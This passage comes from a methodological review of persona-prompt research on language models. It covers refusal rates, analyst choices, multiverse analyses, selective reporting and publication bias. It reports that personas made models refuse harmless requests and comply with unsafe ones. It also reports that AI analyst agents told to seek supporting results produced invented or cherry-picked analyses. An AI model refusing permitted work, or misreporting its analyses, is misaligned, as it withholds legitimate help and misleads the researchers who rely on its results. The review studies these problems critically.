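| All 13 models, the same 28 requests | .215 | .060 |

The raw differences in d′ and the criterion, c, look more alike than these figures suggest because the two measures use different scales. Average d′ ranged from 2.25 to 2.46 between the families that differed significantly, a gap of 0.21, and the gap in c was 0.25. The formula for c halves the sum of the two z values, however, and the formula for d′ includes no such step. On the same scale as d′, the gap in c is 0.50, more than twice as large as the gap in d′.

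More detailed prompts also lowered the criterion, from 0.51 to 0.36, without a significant change in d′. Some of the detailed refusing prompts included a warning against refusing harmless requests, much like the one in the safety monitor persona. This is a reason to doubt that such a warning is enough to protect harmless requests, although the researchers didn't test its effect separately.

Discriminability (d′) depended far more on the model than on the prompt. Among the ten models that received all 850 requests, it ranged from 0.98 for one of the DeepSeek-R1 distillations to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B.

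None of these safety instructions gave the model a name, a job or a character, so they are direct evidence about a persona prompt like the safety monitor only if that prompt's instructions matter more than the identity it assigns. The results for the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rest on 28 to 30 requests each. Only eight of the 28 requests that all the models shared were unsafe, so a single unsafe request changes the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points.

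An LLM judge classified the answers without seeing the requests. When a human rater labelled 105 answers from the frontier models, the judge agreed on 18 of the 21 that the rater called refusals. It agreed on only 5 of the 27 that the rater said offered a safe alternative, and it called 6 of the other 22 refusals. Some of the refusals counted in this study may therefore have been useful help.

### Demographic personas and harmless tasks

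In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied the false alarms that Hu and colleagues left out. They gave 16 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters three harmless tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. The models did these tasks as 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, such as a Black person or a Muslim. The task had nine wordings, and each text appeared with ten randomly chosen combinations of persona and wording out of the 135 possible.

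The models refused 1.4% of the time on the sentence task and 14.7% of the time when rating offensiveness, where individual models' refusal rates ranged from 0% to 87%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas, because the model and the task matter more. They also say the effect shrinks as models become more capable.

Their comparison with persona-free prompts supports a narrower conclusion. The table gives refusal rates on the offensiveness task, and its first column is calculated from the other two.

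| Model | No persona (%) | With persona (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 75.0 | 87.4 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4 | 23.5 | 14.1 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0.0 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Llama 2 refused most of these requests even without a persona, so the model itself was the main cause of its refusals. Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B refused almost none until they were given a persona, so for people using those models, the persona caused almost all of the refusals. Newer versions of Llama and Qwen refused less, but Gemma 2 refused far more than the original Gemma.

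Refusal rates also varied with the persona's identity. Averaged over the models and the two more sensitive tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% with the "Black person" persona and 4.2% with the "able-bodied person" persona. In the Chinese models, Liu and colleagues found that whenever refusal rates differed significantly by the persona's gender, they were higher for female personas.

The role, rather than the task, may have triggered some of these refusals. The researchers counted any reply that began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "as an AI" as a refusal, including disclaimers about being unable to have personal opinions. Those disclaimers also leave the user without a rating, but they are not judgments that the text was dangerous.

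This study can't measure d′ either, because every task was harmless. A persona that raised false alarms by 13 points might also have raised refusals of dangerous requests.

### Fictional characters in long conversations

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, measured both kinds of refusal in models given personas. They had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, play eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The system message described the character and told the model never to break character.

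The researchers wanted to know what happens to a persona over a long conversation. They generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds, each round being one user message and one reply. In half of the dialogues, the user interviewed the character about topics such as childhood memories or favourite books. In the other half, the user made ordinary requests, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. The researchers then cut each dialogue off at ten evenly spaced points from start to end and added a test question at each point. This let them ask a model the same questions at every stage without generating a new conversation for each one.

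The safety questions came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. Many of the safe requests sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a python script?"

At the start of the conversation, the models with personas complied with more unsafe requests and refused more safe ones than the baseline models did. A change in the criterion can't explain this, because it would move both refusal rates in the same direction. Fewer hits and more false alarms mean a lower d′. If the refusal rate in the earlier example fell from 70% to 60% for unsafe requests and rose from 5% to 10% for safe ones, d′ would fall from 2.17 to 1.53, while c would barely change, from 0.56 to 0.51. The personas therefore seem to have made refusals a worse guide to whether a request was dangerous, which the safety instructions of Gupta and Tanwisuth mostly did not do.

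For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address on the grounds that Juno was not some Disney character's personal assistant. That counts as a false alarm, but the refusal came from the character's attitude and had nothing to do with safety. HAL 9000's description includes his catchphrase, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that," which is itself a refusal.

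Failing to refuse a harmful request can be equally harmless. When asked how to snipe a local politician, Gemma 3 4B in the role of Michael Scott, the clueless boss from *The Office*, talked about exposing how out of touch the politician was. Under the scoring rules, any attempt to address the question counted as compliance, however comical. The LLM judge applied those rules reliably, agreeing with a human on 98% of 50 answers, but the scores don't show whether an answer gave dangerous help. The personas may therefore have increased real harm by less than the drop in refusals suggests. Other answers were clearly worse than the baseline's, such as one in which Gemma 3 27B as Lestat engaged with a question about causing pain.

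As the conversations went on, the models with personas refused more of the unsafe requests, moving closer to the baseline's refusal rate. Their personas also faded. Between the first and last test points, the number of word patterns that distinguished their answers from the baseline's fell by 41%. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona prompt.

Refusals of safe requests increased in the interviews, but after conversations about ordinary tasks, the models often gave plain explanations where they would have refused earlier. The gaps between persona and baseline were smaller in larger models but did not disappear, even in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

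Most persona studies test a single message, when the character is at its strongest, so their results may not hold by the fiftieth message. But more than 99.99% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, have 100 rounds or fewer, so results from early in a conversation matter most in practice. Two teams could give the same model the same persona and questions and still disagree about its safety because one asked the questions later in the conversation.

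## Analysts' choices and how far they move a result

Two teams can give the same persona and questions to the same model and still report different results because they process the answers differently. In many-analyst studies, researchers measure the influence of such decisions by giving independent teams the same data and question and letting each team choose its own analysis. Sampling error can't explain why these teams disagree, since they all have the same sample.

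### Red cards and immigration

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players from four European leagues and every referee they had played under in their careers. Twenty teams found that dark-skinned players received significantly more red cards, and the other nine found no significant difference.

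The teams' estimates were more alike than this split suggests. Each estimate was an odds ratio, the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest, so 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, and 27 of the 29 estimates were above 1. Two teams got the same estimate, 1.28, but one had a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.57 and so counted among the twenty, while the other had an interval from 0.77 to 2.13 and counted among the nine. The largest estimate, 2.93, was so imprecise that its interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66.

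The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height. Neither their expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor their ratings of each other's methods explained much of the variation in results. Some of the analyses were still probably poor. Each player appears in the data with many referees, so the observations aren't independent, and several teams didn't account for this. Two of those teams reported intervals of 1.20 to 1.21 and 1.70 to 1.72. Both are implausibly narrow, and they can't both be right about the same quantity.

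The question was also vague, since it could mean the raw difference in red cards or the difference between players who are alike in position, age and build, which is closer to what people mean by racial bias. When the question is limited to racial bias, 486 reasonable regression models of the same data all give odds ratios above 1. The standard deviation of these odds ratios is 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the 29 teams, so much of the original spread probably came from teams answering different questions or using odd methods. Yet only 68% of the 486 results are significant, almost the same share as among the teams, because small differences in method can change whether a result is significant when the effect is close to the threshold.

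Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams international survey data and the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, randomly sampled 20 of these teams and found that 22% of their results were significantly negative, 19% were significantly positive and the rest were not significant. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' written conclusions.

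In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), Engzell objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. They could choose between measures of immigration, and among six measures of support for policy in areas from pensions to housing. Immigration might well affect support in some areas and not others. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answered that they wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which a researcher has a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best possible test. Part of the spread in results may reflect real differences between the hypotheses, but someone who reads only one team's paper still can't tell how much the result depended on that team's choices.

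Neither project involved persona prompts. A benchmark with an answer key leaves analysts fewer decisions than a survey about immigration, so persona researchers given the same data would probably disagree less. But the effects they look for are also small, often a point or two.

### 288 versions of one experiment

In a multiverse analysis, a single team covers the choices that many analysts might make by running every defensible specification and reporting all the results. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists the choices experimenters make when testing language models and argues that many have no principled default. Experimenters also tend not to report these choices. According to *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), researchers often overlook the method they use to extract an answer from a model's reply, or treat it as a technical detail.

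The table shows a small multiverse for one expert persona on one benchmark. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No system prompt; "a helpful assistant"; an irrelevant persona | 3 |
| Placement of the persona | System message; user's message | 2 |
| Temperature | 0; 0.7; 1 | 3 |
| Answer extraction | Fixed text pattern; a language model that reads the reply | 2 |
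| Refusals | Count as wrong; leave out | 2 |
| Scoring of repeated runs | Average; right in at least 51%, 90% or 100% of runs | 4 |

That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 288 specifications, and trying several wordings of the persona would multiply the total again.

Some of these choices can create an effect on their own. Suppose a model answers every question under the baseline and gets 70% right. With the persona, it refuses 10% of the questions and gets 70% of the others right. If the analyst counts refusals as wrong, the persona lowers accuracy by seven points, to 63%. If the analyst leaves them out, accuracy stays at 70%. This choice matters for a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined many questions when Basil and colleagues gave it an expert persona from the wrong field.

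Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that a model will produce the same result each time it runs an analysis. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models carry out the same data analysis, with ten runs of each combination of settings. Even at a temperature of zero, runs with identical settings sometimes produced different estimates.

Suppose the persona makes no difference under any of the 288 specifications. Each test still has a 5% chance of a significant result, so we would expect 288 × 0.05 = 14.4 significant results, about half of them gains. An analyst who tries enough specifications could therefore often find a gain to report.

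A single experiment of this kind may produce far more or far fewer than the average of 14, because the specifications share the same questions and many of the same answers and so tend to succeed or fail together. The table shows the size of this effect if every pair of specifications has the same correlation.

| Correlation between specifications | Expected number significant | Chance of at least one significant result | Chance of at least one significant gain |
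|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 14.4 | 95% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 14.4 | 27% | 14% |
| 1 | 14.4 | 5% | 2.5% |

With a correlation of 0.9, most experiments would yield no significant results, but a few would yield dozens. An analyst who picked the best specification would claim a false gain about 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% for someone who chose one specification in advance. So 40 significant results out of 288 are much weaker evidence than 40 separate studies would be, because all 40 may come from one lucky set of questions.

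To judge the whole set, an analyst can swap the persona and baseline labels at random for each question, recalculate all 288 results, and repeat this many times. This shows how many significant results to expect by chance from these answers.

Some of the options also change the question, as they did for the teams studying immigration. For example, an expert persona could do better than an empty system prompt but no better than an irrelevant persona, and averaging the two comparisons would hide that difference.

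### When a question counts as correct

The scoring rule can reverse a comparison between two prompts even when their average accuracy is the same. Suppose a model answers four questions correctly in 100%, 100%, 40% and 40% of runs with prompt A, and in 95%, 95%, 60% and 30% with prompt B.

| Scoring rule | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | 70% | 70% |
| Right in every run | 50% | 0% |
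| Right in at least 90% of runs | 50% | 50% |
| Right in at least 51% of runs | 50% | 75% |

The best rule depends on the use. Someone who can't tolerate errors needs every answer to be right, while someone who asks several times and takes the most common answer needs only a majority to be right.

The Wharton group that later tested expert personas on six models began with this problem. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times under each of four prompts. One prompt told the model how to format its answer, and another left that instruction out. The table shows how many percentage points higher the share of questions counted as correct was with the instruction.

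| Model | Right 100 times out of 100 | Right at least 90 times | Right at least 51 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +12.1 | +10.1 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o | +8.6 | +5.6 | +1.5 |

The formatting instruction significantly helped both models under the strictest rule but made no significant difference to either under the majority rule. It seems to have made correct answers more consistent without changing which answer the models usually gave. Misread replies could produce the same pattern, because if the grading program fails to find the answer in just one of 100 correct replies, the strictest rule counts the question as a failure.

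The strictest rule also depends on the number of runs. If a model has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly each time, it has a 78% chance of being right in all of 25 runs, but only a 37% chance in all of 100. Two teams that both require perfect consistency therefore apply different standards unless they use the same number of runs.

The effect of politeness also depended on the threshold. With GPT-4o-mini, "Please answer the following question" beat "I order you to answer the following question" by 6.6 points under the majority rule (p = .006), but the difference was not significant under the other two thresholds. The 6.6-point result needs checking, because Meincke and colleagues also compare each of these prompts with the formatted one, and those differences imply a gap of only 4 points.

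They also report that GPT-4o did not significantly beat random guessing by the strictest rule. This sounds worse than it is because they set the guessing score at 25%, which is right for a model that guesses once and then repeats its guess. A model that guessed afresh each time would almost never be right 100 times in a row, as the rule requires.

### Specification curves for prompts

A specification curve plots the estimates from a multiverse analysis in order from lowest to highest, and marks below each one the choices that produced it. A reader can then see how often the effect keeps its sign and which choices raise or lower it.

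In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (2026), Crainic, Yee and Koh applied this method to language models that answer surveys in the persona of a voter. Their multiverse had 2,592 cells across six models. It varied the model, persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of sample answers. They report results for 600 specifications on three questions from a 2024 American election survey.

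The direction of the difference between Democratic and Republican personas was robust, but its size was less trustworthy. The difference had the expected sign in 95% of specifications for two of the questions and 83% for the third, above the chance threshold of about 49% set by a permutation test. On the questions that worked best, the gap between the simulated parties was about 1.7 to 2.2 times the gap between real voters.

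The choice that mattered most varied by question. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16% of the variance in answers and the choice of model for 6.5%. On the other two questions, the model mattered most. A study that varied only the model, as many persona studies do, would have missed the main source of variation on gun control.

A partisan persona practically tells the model which answer to give, so its effect should survive changes to other settings more easily than an expert persona's would. Vaccaro's own example is a better warning about subtle effects: anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 specifications, the measured effect on language models ran from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could pick three models that all showed anchoring and present them as proof of a general effect.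 Some of the variation may be real, however, because the specifications also differed in question content and anchor distance, which could change how strong anchoring is.

### Changing the judge's instructions

Studies that use an LLM judge involve more choices, including how to instruct the judge. In October 2026, Yorke (2026) measured the effect of these instructions in *Behind Aggregate Scores* by changing only the instructions and keeping the answers fixed. GPT-4.1 judged answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 mathematics and coding prompts. A score of 50 means the two models did equally well, and a higher score favours GPT-4.1 mini.

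Yorke ran eight setups, each at least twice and at a temperature of zero. They covered every combination of three choices: whether the judge used the benchmark's standard criteria or put accuracy first, whether it reasoned before its verdict or returned only the verdict, and whether it received a note describing the task as coding assistance.

| Setup | Average score | Prompts with a different outcome from the standard setup |
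|---|---|---|
| Standard, run again unchanged | 53.5 | 21.2% |
| With the coding note | 53.9 | 23.3% |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 26.9% |
| Verdict only | 49.4 | 41.6% |

An unchanged rerun gave a different outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on a fifth of the prompts, but the differences mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point. A judge can therefore be consistent enough to compare two prompts over hundreds of questions and still be unreliable for identifying which questions a persona helped.

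Asking the judge for only a verdict lowered the score by 4.1 points, mainly because the judge called many more ties. GPT-4.1 mini came out ahead in all four setups where the judge reasoned first, with scores of about 53 or 54, but scored just under 50 in all four where the judge didn't. So the setup determined whether one model appeared better or the two appeared equal. Yorke cautions that the standard version without reasoning also dropped other instructions, such as the one to look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

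### AI analysts with personas

Many-analyst studies are slow and expensive with people, but AI agents can repeat an analysis thousands of times. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had four models analyse three datasets, including the one on red cards. They gave the models five personas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models, also audited every run for faults such as invented results, and 3,303 of the 4,946 runs passed.

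The AI analysts disagreed much as the human teams had, and changing the persona shifted their conclusions. The share of runs in which the analyst declared the hypothesis supported differed between the most sceptical persona and the one most eager for confirmation by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

We can learn little from these figures about the effect of an identity, because every condition had an expert persona. Even the neutral prompt began "You are an expert statistician with a PhD". The sceptical prompt added that the analyst suspected the hypothesis was false, and the favourable prompt added that the analyst was already convinced it was true. Results under those two prompts differed modestly. The large shifts came from two prompts that told the model to search exhaustively for supporting results and present the most favourable one, so a model that obeyed would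 report more support. The stronger of these prompts included the words "I DONT CARE HOW".

The audit caught many of the resulting abuses, rejecting 53% and 57% of the runs with the two confirmation-seeking prompts, compared with 21% to 23% for the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them. For one model, Qwen3 Coder, more than 80% of the confirmation-seeking runs failed the audit, so its remaining results come from a small and unusual set of runs.

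Two later studies used the immigration data to test whether a stated belief is enough to change an analysis, and they disagree. Alizadeh and colleagues ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each. Giving them an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their average estimates or their verdicts. However, an explicit instruction to select supporting results raised the share of Claude Code's runs that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, even though its estimates hardly changed.

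Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that belief alone shifted agents' estimates. They gave each agent a short statement for or against immigration and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The two sides' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the difference between human teams with opposing views. The estimates still differed, though by less, when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes.

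Miao and colleagues also traced how the disagreement arose. Each agent tried ten models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 as its final result. The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they chose which models to try next, and their final picks widened the gap. For example, compared with agents that opposed immigration, those that favoured it more often measured it by recent arrivals, which tended to give more positive results, and less often by the total number of immigrants.

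Differences in design may explain why the two studies disagree. Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs and had each agent choose one result out of 100, which gave a belief many chances to affect the outcome. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt, looked at all the estimates, and used newer models.

The agents' many attempts also show that, on this question, the choice of analysis mattered more than sampling error. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications that had passed a review for serious mistakes. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned 0.040, while the average confidence interval of a single analysis was 0.014 wide, so an ordinary confidence interval left out most of the uncertainty.

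To locate a single result within such a range, they propose an m-value. For a result at the high end, the formula is

m = 2 × (share of specifications with a result at least as high)

If a reported persona gain were the third largest of the 288 results in the multiverse above, m would be 2 × 3/288, or about 0.02. The gain would then be unusual among defensible analyses, even if its own p-value looked convincing. It could still be correct, because the unusual specification might be the best one. The m-value also depends on which specifications the analyst includes. Adding many poor ones that happen to give low results would make an ordinary gain look extreme.

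## Selective reporting within and between studies

An analyst can run 288 specifications without misleading readers by publishing all the results. Researchers can select results within a study by trying many prompts and featuring only the one that worked best. Selection can happen again between studies if journals publish the gains and leave out the null results.

### The best of 162 useless personas

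Even if none of the 162 roles tested by Zheng and colleagues affected accuracy, some would appear to help because of sampling error. If the errors were independent, the luckiest role would appear to gain about 2.7 standard errors on average. That is 1.7 percentage points on 2,410 questions and 6 points on 198, if each role changed 10% of the answers and each change was as likely to correct an answer as to spoil it. About four roles would show a statistically significant gain.

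In practice the errors are correlated. All 162 gains share one baseline, as the names and favourite colours did, which by itself produces a correlation of about 0.5. Some of the roles are also nearly identical, since the list includes "mother", "mama", "mamma", "mom" and "mommy". If every pair of gains has correlation ρ, then

average gain of the best role ≈ 2.7 × √(1 − ρ) × standard error

| Correlation between gains | Best gain, 2,410 questions (points) | Best gain, 198 questions (points) | Chance of at least one significant gain |
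|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 12% |

Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles, enough that some could have done significantly better than no role by chance, but none did. Highly correlated errors could explain why none did, and so could the small harm they report for some roles.

One remedy is to divide the usual 5% significance threshold by 162, the number of roles tested. A gain then has to reach 3.6 standard errors, or 2.3 points on 2,410 questions. This prevents most false claims, but the winning role's measured gain will still be too large on average.

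A held-out test set solves both problems. The researcher picks the best role on half of the questions, then compares only that role with the baseline on the other half. If the roles are useless, the average gain on the second half is zero, however many roles were tried. However, the split leaves only 1,205 questions for the final test, which raises the smallest effect it can reliably detect from 1.8 to 2.6 points. A researcher who dislikes the result and tries another role is also selecting again.

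Kong and colleagues picked the best of four teacher prompts using the same algebra questions on which they reported results. Khan and colleagues likewise chose prompts on the questions they reported, giving the best role and placement for each test. A control group of prompts can also show how much the best prompt could gain by luck, as long as it has as many prompts as the group being tested. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that answers varied more between their 162 personas than between the 30 paraphrases in their control group. Comparing the best persona with the best paraphrase would have been unfair, because the best of 30 useless prompts gains only about 2.0 standard errors by chance, and the best of 162 gains more.

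### A 115% improvement

The clearest example of selection within a study concerns emotional appeals, which researchers test in much the same way as personas. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added 11 different phrases to the ends of prompts and reported a relative improvement of 115% on BIG-Bench, a collection of difficult tasks. Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated the improvement from the same published results, averaging all the phrases instead of taking the best, and got 4.42%.

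The scores below are averages over six models and 21 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is the level of human experts. The percentages are calculated from these scores.

| Original prompts | No phrase | Average phrase | Best phrase | Gain, average phrase | Gain, best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 4.4% | 17% |
| Generated by a program | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 118% | 213% |
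| Average of the two gains | | | | 61% | 115% |

Choosing the best phrase explains only part of the difference between 4.42% and 115%. The larger figure matches the average of two gains, one of which started from a score close to zero. Li and colleagues very probably calculated it this way, because the same method reproduces the 8.00% they report for their other benchmark. Vaugrante and colleagues' figure leaves out the program's prompts. Those prompts were so poor that even with the best emotional phrase, the models scored lower than with the ordinary prompts and no emotional phrase.

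The average phrase added 0.45 points to the score of an ordinary prompt. Li and colleagues reported all of these averages, but their abstract gives only the 115%. In their replication, Vaugrante and colleagues picked a phrase at random for each task, so they measured the effect of the average phrase rather than the best one. Accuracy rose by 1%, which was not significant (p = .74).

### Prompt-hacking

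In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) use the title term to mean adjusting a prompt until a model gives the output a researcher wants. They compare it to p-hacking, in which a researcher changes the variables, the sample or the hypothesis until the p-value falls below .05. In both cases the researcher can keep trying until one attempt gets the desired result by chance, then report only that attempt. The researcher need not be dishonest, since each change can seem like an improvement at the time.

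Their essay is an opinion piece about using language models to analyse data and contains no measurements. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured the danger. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. By choosing among the models and a few paraphrased prompts, a researcher could get a significant result for 94.4% of the false hypotheses. For 68.3% of the real effects, some choice of model and prompt gave a significant result in the wrong direction.

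Those figures show what a determined cheat could find, not what researchers usually do. Even an honest researcher who made an arbitrary but reasonable choice of model and prompt would have reached the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the most capable models tested. Missed effects were more common than false ones.

In a persona study, the prompt is the treatment rather than a tool for measuring something else, so trying many prompts is legitimate, and a developer who wants a good one should do it. But it is a mistake to report the best prompt's score on the same questions used to select it. Kosch and Feger recommend that researchers register their prompts in advance and document every later change, which would at least let readers see how many attempts there were.

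### How publication bias inflates an average

Suppose 100 teams each test a persona with a true effect of one point, and each team uses its own set of 198 questions. Six or seven teams will find a significant gain, and those gains will average 5.4 points. If journals publish all of these results and one in five of the others, the average published effect will be 1.90 points, nearly twice the true effect. If every team had used 2,410 questions, the average published effect would be 1.40 points.

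Most corrections for publication bias rely on differences between the results of small and large studies. A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its standard error. Without bias, the large studies cluster near the average and the small ones scatter evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. If journals reject null and negative results, the corner of the plot where small studies with those results would appear is emptier than it should be. The trim-and-fill method adds imaginary studies to that corner until the plot is symmetrical, then recalculates the average.

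Regression methods draw a line through the studies and extend it to a study so large that it has no sampling error. The two most common, known as PET and PEESE, differ only in how they expect the bias to grow:

PET: effect = b₀ + b₁ × SE

PEESE: effect = b₀ + b₁ × SE²

SE is the study's standard error, and b₀ is the corrected effect. With the two averages above, PET gives 1.20 points and PEESE gives 1.36. Both are closer to the true value of 1 than the published averages are, but still too high. Both methods also assume that small studies find larger effects only because of bias. If researchers use small samples where they have good reason to expect a large effect, the correction will remove part of a real effect.

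Selection models instead assume that journals publish a result with a probability that depends on its p-value. In the example, an analyst who knew that journals had published one in five of the other results could count each published one five times and, on average, recover the true effect. Real analysts don't know the ratio, so they estimate it or try several values. They also have to decide whether journals favour any significant result or only those in the expected direction.

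All of these methods rely on the results that researchers chose to report. If researchers report the most favourable of several analyses, even their non-significant results may be too favourable. Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that how well a correction performs depends on how common this kind of selective reporting is, which nobody knows.

### Corrections tested on priming

Priming research offers a rare chance to check these corrections, because later independent replications were hardly affected by publication bias. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found an average effect of d = 0.35 across 352 effects from studies that exposed people to words connected with an action or goal and then measured their behaviour.

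Trim-and-fill lowered the average to 0.31 when one method of estimating the number of missing studies added nine, and to 0.21 when another added 58. Weingarten and colleagues preferred the first method and concluded that bias had little influence. But the difference by publication status is harder to dismiss, with an average of 0.40 for published results, even after the correction, and only 0.12 for unpublished ones.

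In *Priming Behavior* (2023), Dai, Yang and colleagues covered more kinds of prime, including money and religion. They found an average of d = 0.37 across 862 effects and concluded that it was robust to publication bias. The full set of corrections in the manuscript version, whose data differ slightly, shows how much this conclusion depends on the correction method.

| Correction | What it assumes | Corrected d |
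|---|---|---|
| PET | Bias grows with the standard error | −0.02 (not significant) |
| PEESE | Bias grows with the square of the standard error | 0.20 |
| Severe selection, either direction | Journals favour any significant result | 0.28 |
| Severe selection, one direction | Journals favour only significant results in the expected direction | 0.06 (not significant) |

Dai and colleagues set PET aside because it performs poorly when effects vary widely between studies. They preferred the model with selection in either direction because their data contained both negative and positive effects. That is a weak reason, because negative effects would still appear if journals favoured only positive ones, as long as some unfavourable results were reported, and about a quarter of the reports were not journal articles.

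They had a better argument from another selection model, which allows for several effects from the same study. With that model, the average effect stayed significant even if a significant result was 10,000 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one. At that extreme, the estimate rests almost entirely on the non-significant results, so it largely removes the bias caused by journals preferring significant results, but not any bias that researchers introduced before submitting their papers.

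The average effect in the 52 independent replications collected by Mac Giolla and colleagues was almost exactly zero. Among the bias corrections, only PET and the model of selection in one direction gave estimates close to that. If the replications represent the whole literature, the corrections that Dai and colleagues trusted most left nearly all of the bias in place. However, the replications covered a few dozen findings, often famous or doubtful ones, while the meta-analysis covered hundreds of studies.

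### The defence from heterogeneity

A version of the hidden-moderator defence is still possible. If priming works in some settings and fails in others, the average effect could be 0.37 even though many replications failed. Dai and colleagues found that effects varied widely, with some evidence that primes naming a behaviour had weaker effects when people valued that behaviour less.

Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist and prominent critic of the field, replied in *Priming MAY Work*, posted on his blog Replication Index in January 2026. He had ChatGPT write much of the critique. The critique accepts that heterogeneity could in principle reconcile the average effect with the failed replications, but objects that the meta-analysis doesn't identify which studies work, so a researcher planning a new experiment can't use it to predict success or failure. About 90% of the studies in the manuscript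 version had not varied how much people valued the goal, so the data provided little basis for such predictions.

In a longer critique from August, Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), he adds that Dai and colleagues should have reported prediction intervals. Unlike a confidence interval for the average, a prediction interval shows where the true effect in a new study is likely to fall. For a well-measured average it is roughly

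average effect ± 1.96 × τ

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. Dai and colleagues list an earlier meta-analysis of money priming, with an average of d = 0.31 and a τ² of 0.117. The confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.36, which looks reassuringly narrow. But τ is 0.34, so the prediction interval runs from −0.36 to 0.98. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 18% of them are below zero, meaning that the prime has the opposite effect to the one predicted.

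Schimmack's most striking evidence is that preregistered studies in the meta-analysis averaged about d = 0.02, compared with 0.37 for the rest. He calls this fatal to the claim that priming is robust. Only three of the 224 reports mentioned preregistration, so the contrast is thin evidence by itself, as Dai and colleagues say of their own finding. It is more persuasive alongside the independent replications and the money-priming analysis, which also found no significant effect in preregistered studies.

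He also points out that 84% of the effects came from primes that people could consciously see. Some of those effects may be real, because a visible reminder can influence people in ordinary ways, but they don't show that primes work without people realising it. Someone who uses the heterogeneity defence can therefore still argue that some primes may work, but not that priming works in general.

### What is known about persona prompts

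Nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis of persona prompts or measured publication bias in research on them. The closest thing is a survey by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers in October 2024 and found 170 that mentioned personas or role-play. Nine of these used personas explicitly to improve a model's performance, and the researchers found another 12 among papers citing those nine.

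The survey found weaknesses that could exaggerate the benefit of personas. Some papers lacked baselines, and one used a stronger model to process the persona's responses. Fifteen of the 21 papers tested only OpenAI models, so a quirk of those models could look like a general effect. But the survey did not collect effect sizes, and it can't show how often researchers find no effect. It included only papers that used personas to improve performance, which excluded critical studies such as the one by Zheng and colleagues.

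Publication bias is still plausible. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026), a review of 286 conference papers, warns that papers in which prompting worked may be more likely to be accepted. There is also no record when someone briefly tries an expert persona, sees no improvement and deletes it.

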